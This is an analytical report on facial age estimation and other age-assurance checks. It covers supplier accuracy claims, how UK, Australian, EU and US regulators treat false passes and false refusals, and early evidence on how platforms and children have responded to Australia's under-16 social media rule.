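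John Pane, the chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial* reported that he criticised the trial's methods and accused the government of chasing sound bites. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, argued that the findings "accidentally prove the social media age ban is unworkable". A lobby group representing Meta and Google also objected, though its members have to pay for and enforce the ban.

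The Free Speech Union of Australia, the trial's most detailed critic, objects that the trial team chose its only peer reviewer and that the ethics committee included the trial's own lawyer and three representatives of KJR. It also suspects that the laboratory photographs came from a public collection on which suppliers could have trained their software. The results don't clearly support this suspicion. Yoti did better in the laboratory, where it let through 35% of 14-year-olds, than in schools, where it let through 40%, but Persona did slightly better in schools. The comparison is a weak test, because the laboratory set included images from the schools.

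The group's conclusion that no tested product is fit for use rests partly on results without a buffer, which is a harsh standard. But some of its examples are serious by any standard. The group reports that software from the supplier Privately let 43% of 10-year-olds past an age limit of 16 in the school tests. Part D describes the same product as "operationally ready".

### Suppliers' white papers and certificates

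The gap by skin tone that the trial found at 16 is evidence against Yoti's claim to be accurate across gender and skin tone, as is the gap NIST found between girls and boys. The trial gives more support to the company's claims about average error, since the MAE of its software in the laboratory test was about one year at ages 16 to 18. But with a limit of 18 and no buffer, the software let through 27% of 17-year-olds and refused 53% of 18-year-olds.

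The first accuracy figure in Yoti's white paper combines everyone aged 13 to 17. This makes false passes look rarer, because 13-year-olds are easier to stop than 17-year-olds. In the Australian laboratory test, Yoti's false-pass rate at an age limit of 18 was 9% for the whole age range, a third of the rate for 17-year-olds. The white paper also uses "true positive" for a child whom the software correctly places below a limit, whereas the trial uses it for someone who correctly passes.

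Paravision's *Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial Analysis* shows how much a ranking can depend on how the results are averaged. Paravision makes the age-estimation software inside Persona's product. The paper, which Paravision calls an "independent review", puts Persona first in the trial with an MAE of about 1.55 years, ahead of an unnamed competitor at 1.66. Paravision acknowledges that it did not weight the results by sample size, so an age group with two photographs counts as much as one with 360.

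Weighting the laboratory results by the number of photographs at each age reverses the order of Persona and Yoti. When all ages count equally, Persona's average error is 1.58 years and Yoti's is 1.80. With weighting, Persona's is 1.51 and Yoti's is 1.45. Yoti also had the smaller error at every age from 13 to 19, the range that matters most for the limits in question.

Certificates are also hard to interpret. Paravision advertises a certificate from ACCS for "Highly Effective Compliance" and a score of 100% in an optional ACCS evaluation of bias. In ACCS's own trial, Persona's product, which uses Paravision's software, let through almost twice as many under-16s with the darkest skin as with the lightest. The certified version may differ from the one tested, but an operator that saw only the certificate would have no reason to expect such a gap.

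A certificate may also cover a different age limit from the one an operator has to enforce. Under a certification proposal published by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, the supplier would choose the age at which the certifier tests its product. Software that works well for an age limit of 13 could then get a certificate even if it performs badly for a limit of 18.

High grades for technical readiness can also be misleading, because the readiness scale measures how finished a product is, and a product can reach the top while making frequent errors. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* lists Unissey among the suppliers that the trial placed at the top level, for being "ready for deployment". The Free Speech Union of Australia notes that Unissey let 84% of 15-year-olds through a limit of 16 in the school tests. NIST had similar results,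 with about a fifth of 17-year-olds passing at a challenge age of 25.

### What suppliers gain

Suppliers earn money from age checks, so they benefit when governments believe the checks work. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* presented the trial as part of the evidence for its guidance to social media companies, which face fines of up to A$49.5 million. A favourable trial therefore helps every supplier, including those with poor results.

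Suppliers compete for contracts from operators, which notice lost customers more readily than false passes. Operators therefore tend to favour software with few false refusals, as long as the supplier can also show a certificate or a good ranking. A supplier that also sells document checks has less reason to reduce false refusals, because a refusal can bring it a second fee.

A supplier can also choose which results to advertise. NIST alone publishes several measures for each algorithm, broken down by age, sex, birthplace and type of photograph, so many companies can truthfully claim to be ranked first on some measure. Buyers would learn more from the false-pass rate at the age limit they have to enforce, but a supplier that does badly on that measure can leave it out.

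None of these suppliers appears to publish error rates from live use. One reason is that neither the supplier nor the operator usually knows the true age of a person who passes. They do learn the ages of people who fail the face check and then show a document, so they could publish a partial rate of false refusals. Measuring false passes would require test users of known age. Independent testers are also short of suitable photographs, because the data gaps that the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology identified affect testing as well as training. If only one supplier published its live error rates, it would look worse than its competitors, so disclosure is unlikely unless regulators or large customers demand it from every supplier.

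## What error rates laws, regulators and standards accept

Regulators could require operators to disclose their error rates, or could cap those rates, but very few have proposed a cap. Most laws on age checks describe the required result in words, such as "highly effective" or "reasonable steps", and leave a regulator to explain what an operator should do. Many US states prescribe the method instead.

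### The UK's "highly effective" test

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites that publish pornography to use age verification or age estimation so that children are "not normally able" to encounter it. The check must be highly effective at correctly determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the regulator, breaks this test into four criteria in its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025). It applies the same criteria to services where users post pornography, such as social media.

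| Criterion | Meaning | Main steps for the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical accuracy | How well the method determines age in laboratory tests | Evaluate it with suitable metrics; use a challenge age with age estimation |
| Robustness | How well it does so in actual use | Test it in varied conditions; counter tricks that children can easily use |
| Reliability | Whether its results are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence | Monitor AI systems for unstable results; use trustworthy data |
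| Fairness | How far it avoids bias and discriminatory outcomes | Test it on diverse data; compare errors between groups |

None of the four has a pass mark. For software that answers yes or no, Ofcom suggests measuring the true positive, false positive and false negative rates. For software that estimates an age, it suggests the standard deviation, the mean absolute percentage error and the cumulative score, which is the share of estimates within a set number of years of the true age. Like the mean absolute error, none of these three directly shows how many 17-year-olds get past a challenge age. The operator has to record the results and be satisfied that they are good enough. It can run the tests itself or rely on its supplier's.

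Ofcom comes closest to setting a limit in its examples of operators that break the rules. One such operator sets its challenge age so low that "a material number of children" pass. Ofcom doesn't define "material", and the number of children who pass depends on how many try as well as on the error rate. A site that wrongly passes 2% of a million underage attempts lets in 20,000 children, four times as many as a site that wrongly passes 50% of 10,000.

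The word "normally" in the Act also allows some false passes. Ofcom accepts that some children may get round any check, and expects operators to deal only with methods that children can easily use and might reasonably be expected to try.

### Challenge 25, from shops to software

The best-known number in Ofcom's guidance, the age of 25, comes from British shops. In 2009 the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group, a body of large alcohol retailers, raised the age threshold of an earlier scheme, Challenge 21, to 25. Staff ask any customer who looks younger than 25 to prove they are over 18. Scotland made 25 the legal minimum for such policies in 2011, while shops in England and Wales can choose a lower age.

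The retailers chose 25 for cashiers who judge age by eye, long before anyone measured the error rates of today's software. The fallback check is also easier in a shop, where the customer shows a card to somebody who keeps no copy. An online customer may have to send a document to an unfamiliar company. Ofcom takes its description of the online version from a 2022 report by the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), the body that later ran the Australian trial.

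Ofcom illustrates how an operator might set the challenge age with a hypothetical example of software that has a significant risk of misjudging a 17-year-old by seven years. It suggests a buffer of eight years and concludes that an age limit of 18 calls for a challenge age of 25. The sum is wrong unless the buffer is added to 17, because 18 plus eight is 26.

The example is also unclear about whether someone estimated to be exactly 25 needs a further check. People estimated to be over 25 do not, and people below the challenge age do. NIST's tests showed that this ambiguity can matter a great deal when software estimates age in whole years.

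Ofcom doesn't say how likely a seven-year error must be to count as a "significant risk", and that threshold considerably affects the challenge age a service needs. In NIST's tests, regula-000 needed a challenge age three years higher to hold false passes among 17-year-olds to 1% than to hold them to 5%.

Ofcom considered recommending a single challenge age. *Age assurance and children's access*, its January 2025 statement on its guidance, explains that the right age depends on the software and the rest of the process, and that less accurate software needs a higher one. NIST's results strongly support this. But this reasoning doesn't count against a uniform false-pass rate. Ofcom could tell every operator to let through no more than 5% of 17-year-olds and leave each one to work out which challenge age achieves that.

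Without such a figure, many operators have set a challenge age well below 25. Among the services that told Ofcom they applied one, the most common was 21. On NIST's photographs, even regula-000 and idemia-002, two of the best algorithms, needed a challenge age of 23 to keep false passes among 17-year-olds to 5%.

### The same words at 16

The UK's planned social media ban for under-16s uses the same phrase, "highly effective", for checks at a new age limit of 16. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers impose the ban through regulations, which the government expects to put before Parliament by the end of 2026. In a letter to Ofcom, published as DSIT's *June progress statement*, the technology secretary asked for a rapid assessment of what counts as a highly effective check at 16.

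The answer, Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), came out on 29 October. Ofcom judged each method by its four existing criteria, according to the news site VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). It found four methods that can work:

- matching a photo ID to a live image of the user
- digital identity services
- checks against bank records
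- facial age estimation

Ofcom lists seven methods for checking a limit of 18. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, explains that credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based checks were dropped for a limit of 16 because they can only show that a person is 18 or over. Adults can still use them to prove that they are over 16. For facial age estimation, which can be a few years out, Ofcom suggests a challenge age backed by a second check.

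In 2024 Ofcom had been much more doubtful about whether technology could tell children of different ages apart. It decided against recommending that services set a minimum age in their terms, a question that mostly concerned the common limit of 13. Biometric Update's *UK peers slam Ofcom refusal to require biometric age estimation* quotes its reasons. Ofcom saw "limited independent evidence" that the technology could distinguish children's ages to a highly effective standard, and feared a "serious impact on children's ability to access services". The risk of false refusals was therefore part of its case against the recommendation.

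Better software doesn't seem to have removed that risk. NIST's results suggest that even strong software would send most 16-year-olds to a fallback check if it had to stop nearly all 15-year-olds. The change came more from the government's decision to impose a ban, which left Ofcom to say how platforms could enforce it.

The second check will therefore have to let in most of the 16-year-olds who use the face check. Reports differ on how many have the documents it requires. According to Stanciuc, Ofcom estimates that 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID. VPNLab applies the 94% to everyone aged 16 and over, and says that 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. VPNLab's version seems more plausible, because 150,000 is about 9% of the roughly 1.6 million people of those ages in the UK, while Stanciuc's version would leave only 6% without photo ID.

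If all 150,000 wanted an account and face checks refused 80% of them, 120,000 people who are old enough would need another way to prove their age. Bank records could help some of them, since Ofcom estimates that about 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account. But teenagers without a passport or licence may be less likely to have one.

VPNLab reports that Ofcom doesn't accept age inference as an entry check at 16 but sees it as a way to find under-16s who have already got in. Platforms already rely on inference in Australia. In June, Ofcom told the government in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* (Griffiths, 2026) that the evidence did not yet show that inference could deliver "an effective, privacy-preserving solution" for an under-16 ban. Ofcom's July report lets services that use inference at 18 justify it with reliable evidence. But without a target rate, a service can't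 know in advance what its evidence has to show.

Ofcom will consult on draft guidance once the regulations are before Parliament. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, expects "motivated children" to look for ways round the ban and compares it to the laws on underage drinking. The government presents "highly effective" as a tougher standard than Australia's "reasonable steps". Whether it is tougher in practice depends on how many false passes each regulator tolerates, which neither phrase specifies.

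### Australia, the EU and Germany

Australia's Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. A platform that takes such steps complies even if some under-16s get through. In guidance published in September 2025, the eSafety Commissioner rejects self-declaration alone and encourages platforms to use several methods in succession, but sets no minimum accuracy. The Commissioner also expects platforms to give users a way to challenge wrong decisions.

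The Act protects people without documents more directly. A platform may not insist on a government-issued document or an accredited digital identity unless it also offers a reasonable alternative. This would rule out the document-only fallback that shut out the 19-year-old in the earlier example. But the alternative may be a face check, which doesn't help a 16-year-old who has already failed one.

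In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In its July 2025 guidelines on how to do this, the European Commission recommends age verification for pornography and gambling, and accepts age estimation where the risks are lower. It assesses methods by general qualities such as accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination, but sets no maximum error rate. It also recommends that platforms offer more than one method and let users complain about a wrong assessment. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the Act.

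The Commission recommends verification for the riskiest services, so it largely avoids having to decide how many 17-year-olds a face check may let through. The drawback is that more adults have to produce a document or a digital credential.

Operators in Germany can be more certain that regulators accept the design of a particular age-check system. The Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM), a joint body of the state media regulators, assesses systems that suppliers submit and publishes a list of those it considers adequate. However, the public can't tell from the list how often a system errs.

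### US state laws

Texas's pornography law, H.B. 1181, requires "reasonable age verification methods" on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual material harmful to minors. Sites can use digital identification, a check based on government-issued ID, or a commercially reasonable method that uses transactional data, such as mortgage or employment records. An operator complies by using any of these methods, whatever its error rate.

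In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. The justices disagreed over how much justification Texas needed for the burden on adults. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive law could achieve the same aim.

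The ruling weakens the constitutional case of adults whom a check wrongly refuses, because the majority treated the burden of proving one's age as incidental to keeping minors out. The Court decided only whether Texas could demand proof of age, not how many adults a check could exclude before the burden became too great. A challenge based on the measured rate at which checks ultimately exclude adults might therefore still be possible, though its chances would be uncertain.

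Social media laws are harder to defend in court because they also restrict speech that minors have a right to see. Mississippi requires platforms to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to verify users' ages. In August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the state to enforce this law while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

New York has come closest to a numerical rule. In September 2025 the state's attorney general proposed regulations on addictive social media feeds that would cap the share of minors whom a check wrongly classes as adults. The caps would be looser for older teenagers, because errors become more common near the age limit.

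### What the technical standards require

The international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025 is a framework that defines terms, describes the characteristics an age assurance system should have, including its performance, privacy and security, and sets out indicators suppliers can use to describe how effective their systems are. It doesn't fix an acceptable rate of false passes or false refusals, but leaves that decision to whoever sets the policy for a given age limit.

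IEEE 2089.1-2024, an online age verification standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to setting limits. It grades checks by level of confidence, so a regulator or customer can require a particular level. It is also the source of the 1% limit that ACCS decided not to use in its bias test.

A certificate therefore does not necessarily show that an age check is accurate. If a standard specifies what to measure but sets no required result, an auditor can properly certify a supplier that correctly measured its false-pass rate as 20%. Ofcom says in its guidance that certification is "not an automatic means of compliance", although it may help an operator show that it considered the four criteria.

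Some operators appear to count other evidence as certification. When Ofcom asked operators how they knew their checks were accurate, several cited independent testing or certification of their supplier. Their examples included NIST's tests and technology readiness levels, neither of which shows that a product meets a minimum standard of accuracy.

### The argument over numerical limits

In Ofcom's consultations of December 2023 and May 2024, suppliers urged it to consider numerical performance thresholds. Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness* reports Ofcom's reply that these "may play a role, along with our criteria-based approach, over time". When the technology secretary asked Ofcom for an assessment of age assurance at 16, Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what highly effective age assurance* suggested that the result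 might be a statistical baseline for accuracy.

Commercial interests probably explain some of these positions. Yoti objected to letting platforms assess and set their own challenge ages, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites*. A supplier with accurate software gains from a limit that less accurate competitors can't meet. Google, which has to run checks on its own services, told Ofcom that age inference should need only "a reasonable level of accuracy" rather than a specific range, to avoid disproportionate burdens.

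The main argument for a limit on errors is that people can't tell from a site's challenge age how many minors it lets through. Two sites that advertise a challenge age of 25 can let through very different shares of 17-year-olds, depending on their software. If both had to keep that share to 5% or less, parents and regulators would know roughly how much protection each gave. An operator with good software would also know how far it could safely lower its challenge age, which would spare some adults a document check.

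**Enforcement.** A regulator could prove a breach of a numerical limit without arguing about what "material" means, but it would need a fair number of testers. If 59 underage testers try a check and none gets through, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate at which underage users get through is below 5%. But a good system with a true rate of 2.4% would stop all 59 only about a quarter of the time. To have roughly a four-in-five chance of confirming that such a system is below 5%, the regulator would need about 400 testers and could allow up to 12 to get through.

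British trading standards officers send underage volunteers into shops to try to buy alcohol. Sending hundreds of 17-year-olds to pornography sites to test their age checks would be much harder to justify. A regulator could instead have them use the same software, with the same settings, on a test page.

A product's measured error rate depends on the ages of the people tested and the quality of the images. A rule of "no more than 5%" would therefore mean very little unless it also named the ages of the test users, the kind of images and the number of attempts allowed. Much of the case against a limit rests on this objection. It shows how detailed a limit has to be, but a standard without a number has the same problem, because the operator still has to choose a test and has a reason to choose one that makes its error rate look low.

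Ofcom wants its guidance to be flexible, technology-neutral and future-proof, and a fixed limit on error rates could soon become too lax. The lowest false-pass rate in NIST's tests more than halved between May 2024 and August 2025. But Ofcom already tells operators to review their technology periodically, and it could review the limit in the same way.

Stanciuc reports that Dawes gave the BBC a different reason for leaving the choice to platforms: countries that set strict rules for pornography sites found that the rules did not work. This is a reason not to dictate the method, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a limit on errors, because each platform could still choose any method that met the limit.

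A service could easily meet a limit on false passes alone by refusing nearly everybody. In the Australian trial, Rigr AI's software refused almost all 18-year-olds. It would comfortably meet a 5% limit on false passes that Yoti's software would miss.

Face software can't meet limits on both false passes and false refusals for people close to the age limit. Across the 33 algorithms NIST tested, at a challenge age of 25, the pass rate for 18-year-olds was at most eight percentage points higher than for 17-year-olds. An algorithm that passed no more than 5% of 17-year-olds would therefore pass no more than 13% of 18-year-olds and refuse at least 87% of them. A limit on false refusals would make more sense if it counted only people who were still refused after they had a chance to use the fallback check.

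The acceptable rates could also differ between age limits. Biometric Update's *Highly effective age assurance poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA* reported that the Age Verification Providers Association, the suppliers' trade body, proposed a lower standard for children called "Broadly Effective Age Assurance". The association argued that strict verification at 13 would be impractical because fewer records exist for children. This reasoning holds for anyone too young to have the usual documents, though the proposal would also bring the association's members more business.

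On balance, the objections seem to be reasons to specify a limit carefully rather than to have none. A rule could cap the rate of false passes for each year of age just below the legal age, both on average and in the group with the highest rate. It could also require operators to report the share of people of legal age who are still refused after all checks. A regulator could first make operators publish these rates, then set the caps once it knew what good systems achieve.

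### Which error costs the operator more

The table compares how four regimes treat the two errors. The penalties are maximums for inadequate checks, not prices per child.

| Regime | Limit on false passes | Maximum penalty | Alternative methods | Remedy for a wrong refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, limit of 18 | No number; checks must be "highly effective" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Operators should consider offering several | Ofcom recommends appeals on user-to-user services |
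| Australia, limit of 16 | No number; "reasonable steps" | A$49.5 million | Compulsory if the platform asks for government ID | eSafety expects a way to seek review |
| EU, Digital Services Act | No number; general criteria | 6% of worldwide turnover | Commission recommends more than one | Commission recommends a complaints process |
| Texas, limit of 18 | No number; listed methods | $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in | Operator chooses from the list | None specific to age checks |

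The UK figures come from Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying revenue, whichever is higher, so it is £18 million for any company with qualifying revenue below £180 million.

Operators are much less accountable for false refusals. In its guidance on pornography, Ofcom tells operators to fulfil the four criteria but only to "consider" accessibility and interoperability, the principles meant to ensure that adults are not "unduly prevented" from seeing legal content. The duties it summarises for sites that publish their own pornography include checks, written records and a public summary, but no appeals process. Its children's code does recommend an appeals process for user-to-user services. In its July report, Ofcom asks services to count the appeals they uphold and to investigate if the proportion is high. These counts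 are one of the few ways a regulator could learn about false refusals in live use.

Equality law can make some refusals expensive. Fairness is one of Ofcom's four criteria for a "highly effective" check, so a UK check that wrongly refuses one ethnic group far more often than another might fail that test and expose the operator to the main fine. A check that refuses every group at the same rate doesn't carry this risk, no matter how many adults it turns away.

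Privacy law protects refused users mainly at the fallback stage. UK data protection law allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so an operator that collects passports takes on a second legal risk. Texas can fine a site $10,000 each time it unlawfully keeps identifying information. In Australia, platforms must destroy data collected for age checks after using it. People in the UK and the EU can also contest fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, but being kept out of one website may not qualify.

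The law therefore makes false passes the more expensive error in all four regimes, although lost customers may cost an operator more than either kind of penalty. Whether they do depends heavily on the operator's size and the chance of enforcement. Suppose adequate checks would reduce a UK site's annual revenue of £5 million by a tenth, or £500,000. The site would save money by complying if it faced more than about a 3% annual chance of the maximum fine. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and at a more realistic fine of £1 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

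## Australia's under-16 rule in operation

Australia's rule against social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. Because the rule sets no maximum error rate, each platform had to decide whom to check and how strictly. The national online safety regulator, eSafety, has since published two detailed reports on the results. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), published in March, describes what platforms did in the first three months and draws partly on 23 notices that legally required them to answer questions. *Early days, early insights* (2026) presents a survey of children and their parents.

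Before the rule began, eSafety assessed ten platforms as covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Several smaller services, including Bluesky and Yubo, told eSafety that they considered themselves covered too. Since March, eSafety has been investigating five of the ten (Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube). Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, so the five platforms belong to four companies.

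### How platforms chose whom to check

Under-16s who had given their real birth date were the easiest to find. Platforms seem to have started with them, since eSafety says the first removals missed some accounts with a declared age over 16.

At least one platform then told users who had declared an age under 16 that they could take an age check to stay if the age on their account was wrong. The platform explained to eSafety that this would avoid locking out people who had entered the wrong age by mistake. eSafety thought that many children would obviously "have a go", and that platforms offering face estimation to 14- and 15-year-olds must have known that many would pass.

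The pre-law trial supports eSafety on this point, since children of these ages passed most tests when there was no buffer. The declared age was also better evidence than the face check, because few adults have a reason to claim to be 14. Suppose that 1,000 users have declared an age of 14 or 15, and that 950 of them told the truth. If they all take a face check that passes 60% of the children and 90% of the others, it will pass 570 children and 45 people who are old enough. About 93% of the users who keep their accounts this way would be underage. These numbers are invented, apart from the 60%, which is close to the trial's result for 14-year-olds. A document check would have let the 50 people with a wrong birth date prove their age, and it would have passed far fewer children.

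Users who had declared an age of 16 or over were harder to sort by age. Some platforms logged out every Australian account holder and required a check from an outside supplier before letting them back in. Others relied on age inference, which Meta (2026) says it applies to posts, comments, bios and captions. eSafety found that some platforms had inference models but did not use them for the new rule, and that others used very few signals. Some models appeared to take months to flag an account with high confidence.

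Most platforms did not use an outside age check at sign-up or soon afterwards, although many used one when somebody tried to raise the age on an existing account. A 13-year-old who gave a false age at sign-up could therefore avoid the check faced by one who gave their real age and later tried to change it. Some platforms temporarily blocked people who entered an under-16 birth date, in some cases for only a few hours, after which the child could try again with a different date.

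Parents could also report a child's account, which should have given platforms an easy way to decide whom to check. eSafety found that some platforms accepted reports only about children under 13, and that some asked for proof that the person reporting was the child's parent, such as a lawyer's letter. On other platforms, moderators looked through the account for signs of the user's age and left it open if they found none. eSafety would prefer platforms to treat a report as a reason to require an age check.

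### Thresholds and repeated attempts

The March report doesn't give any platform's challenge age. In one of its illustrative cases, face-estimation software estimates a 14-year-old's age as 16 and the child keeps the account, which could happen only if the platform used no buffer. eSafety doesn't attribute the case to a particular platform, so it is weak evidence about actual settings. But it fits the prediction that services with a limit of 16 would use small buffers and let through many 14- and 15-year-olds.

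The evidence on retries is firmer. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although eSafety says good practice is no more than five. Repeated attempts can undo much of the benefit of a buffer. In the trial, a two-year buffer would have given Yoti a false-pass rate of 4% for 15-year-olds. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give a child a 34% chance of passing. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but children can change the lighting, their expression or their make-up between them.

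Some platforms also let users repeat the same age check whenever something suggested that they were under 16. In another of eSafety's illustrative cases, a 15-year-old passes a face check, the child's father reports the account, and the platform offers another face check, which the child also passes. eSafety's guidance calls for a stronger second method in this situation, such as a check against bank records or an identity document.

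eSafety reports that some platforms have since capped the number of attempts after it raised the problem.

### How many accounts platforms removed

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they identified as belonging to under-16s. By early March they had stopped more than 300,000 others from signing in. The second figure includes older accounts that platforms had missed and attempts to create new ones.

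In January, Meta reported removing about 544,000 accounts across Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Burke, 2026, *Meta shuts over 544,000 Australian accounts after ban*). By 30 June, its total for Facebook and Instagram was 756,000, with 462,000 on Instagram and 294,000 on Facebook (PPC Land, *Meta blocks 756,000 under-16 accounts in Australia in seven months*). On 6 December, its total reached 1,536,000 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*).

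Meta made more than 500,000 of these removals before the rule took effect. That leaves roughly 250,000 between then and the end of June. Meta removed another 780,000 accounts in the next five months, about four times the earlier monthly rate. It attributes its progress to AI detection, easier reporting and stronger blocks on repeat registration. Some of the accounts removed after June were probably new, but the increase suggests that many under-16s were on Facebook and Instagram undetected in June.

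These totals don't measure how many children lost access. One child can have accounts on several platforms, or several accounts on one. Platforms also had to remove accounts that nobody was using, because a child who lost an active account could otherwise have switched to a dormant one. A child who returns after each removal can be counted several times. A platform could therefore report a high count because it detects children well or because it fails to keep them out. eSafety warns against using the early figures to judge compliance.

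### What children and parents reported

Surveys can count children instead of accounts. eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, in November and December 2025, and surveyed 1,021 of them again in March and April 2026. Among the 803 who were still under 16 at the second survey, the share with an account on at least one of the ten assessed platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%.

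| Platform | Had an account before the rule | Had an account in March–April 2026 | Used it in the past four weeks, March–April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Any of the ten | 52.4% | 42.1% | 81.5% |

The falls on Instagram and Facebook were too small for eSafety to rule out chance, even though Meta removed half a million accounts. Many of those accounts may have been duplicates or unused, and the survey counted an account only if the child had used that platform in the previous four weeks.

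About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the rule still had one three months later. These children made up 37% of all those surveyed, and another 5% had an account only in the second survey. Among children with an account beforehand, 34.7% reported that a platform had closed one because of the law, but only about a quarter no longer had any account, probably because some kept an account elsewhere or opened a new one.

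In an earlier survey of 898 parents, conducted in January and early February, 49.7% recalled that their child had an account before the rule, and 31.3% reported that the child still had one. That is a drop of 18 percentage points, compared with ten in the children's survey. The parents' survey also included children aged 8 and 9, and relied on memory for the earlier figure. Parents may also not know about every account. Among children who told eSafety in the second survey that they had recently used social media, 33.3% had a parent who was unaware of it, up from 23.3% before the rule. The children's survey is probably the better guide, because the same children answered before and after the rule.

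Children may also have become less willing to admit to an account once the law barred it, which would exaggerate the fall, although the law doesn't penalise children or their parents. They were about four months older in the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the share with accounts might have risen without the rule. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate these effects. Part of the sample came from online panels that do not recruit at random. eSafety was also evaluating a scheme that it enforces, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

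### Use without an account

The share of children who had used at least one of the ten platforms in the past four weeks fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 81.5%. The 81.5% includes children who were not evading the rule, because the law restricts accounts and anyone can watch YouTube without one. YouTube accounts for much of the gap between use and account ownership, since 73.6% of the children used it but only 23.3% had their own YouTube account.

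Most of the 13% of children who lost all their accounts kept using at least one of the platforms without an account. Only 3% of the full sample lost all their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Another 20% used the platforms without an account before and after the rule.

Losing an account can still change what a child sees and does. A March 2026 rule by Australia's communications minister ties coverage more closely to features the government considers harmful, such as recommendations based on a user's information and endless feeds for logged-in users. A child watching as a guest may lose some of these features. One child aged 10 to 12 told eSafety that guest viewing was "limited".

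But some children without their own accounts use those of parents, siblings or friends, with the same features as before. On TikTok, account ownership fell by 6.5 percentage points while use fell by only about one point, and shared accounts may explain some of that gap. The survey doesn't separate guest viewing from borrowed accounts, so the 81.5% is a poor measure of whether age checks work and of how much the rule has reduced harm.

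The relevant outcome for an age check is whether an under-16 has an account. Use matters more to a policymaker who wants children to spend less time on these platforms, and the survey found little change in use. About three in five children reported using social media at least daily, both before and after the rule.

### The test of 50 new accounts

In July 2026 the firm that had run the government's trial tested sign-up by opening 50 accounts with a declared age of 16. No platform asked for proof of age. Reports of the test differ on how many platforms it covered, so it is safest to treat the 50 sign-ups as a single result and not as evidence about any one platform.

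The result supports eSafety's March finding that most platforms didn't check age near sign-up, and it doesn't depend on children's memory or honesty. If the 50 sign-ups were independent, the absence of any request for proof would make it unlikely that platforms asked for it in more than about 6% of such cases. The sign-ups weren't independent, because a platform probably treats similar ones alike, but the test is still good evidence that a false birth date was enough to open an account.

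The test provides no error rate for age estimation, because no platform asked the testers for a selfie or a document. It covered only sign-up, so it can't show whether age inference would have caught a real 14-year-old weeks or months later. A company that makes its money from testing age checks also gains if platforms have to use more of them, but that doesn't explain why none of the 50 sign-ups led to a request for proof.

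### Estimator error, missing checks and returning users

An under-16 can have an account because the software misjudged their age, because the platform never checked it, or because they came back after the platform removed them. eSafety asked the children who still had accounts why, and let them choose several answers, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason the child gave | Share | What it suggests |
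| --- | --- | --- |
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% | No check |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | Usually no check |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% | Estimator error |
| The child used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% | A check that the child deceived |
| A parent helped the child get round the check | 10.9% | Unclear |
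| The child opened a new account after removal | 8.5% | Return |
| The child used a VPN, which can hide a user's location | 7.4% | Avoided the Australian rules |

The most common answer was that no platform had asked. Parents also chose this answer most often in their survey, including 66.8% of those whose child had kept an account. By platform, the share of children who chose it ranged from 28.2% on Facebook to 48.7% on YouTube. Facebook was the only one of the five largest platforms where more children pointed to the age listed on their account than said they had not been asked.

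These answers can't show everything a platform did. Some of the children who reported that nobody had asked them may have been checked without knowing it, by software that examined the account and wrongly concluded that its owner was an adult. Some with a listed age of 16 or over may have passed a face check that raised it. But eSafety's findings from the platforms and the 50-account test also point to missing checks, so the main conclusion doesn't rest on the survey alone.

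Estimator error was a smaller but not trivial cause. The 18.2% amounts to about 8% of all the children surveyed. It isn't the software's error rate, because many children whom the software correctly stopped lost their accounts and so don't appear in this part of the survey.

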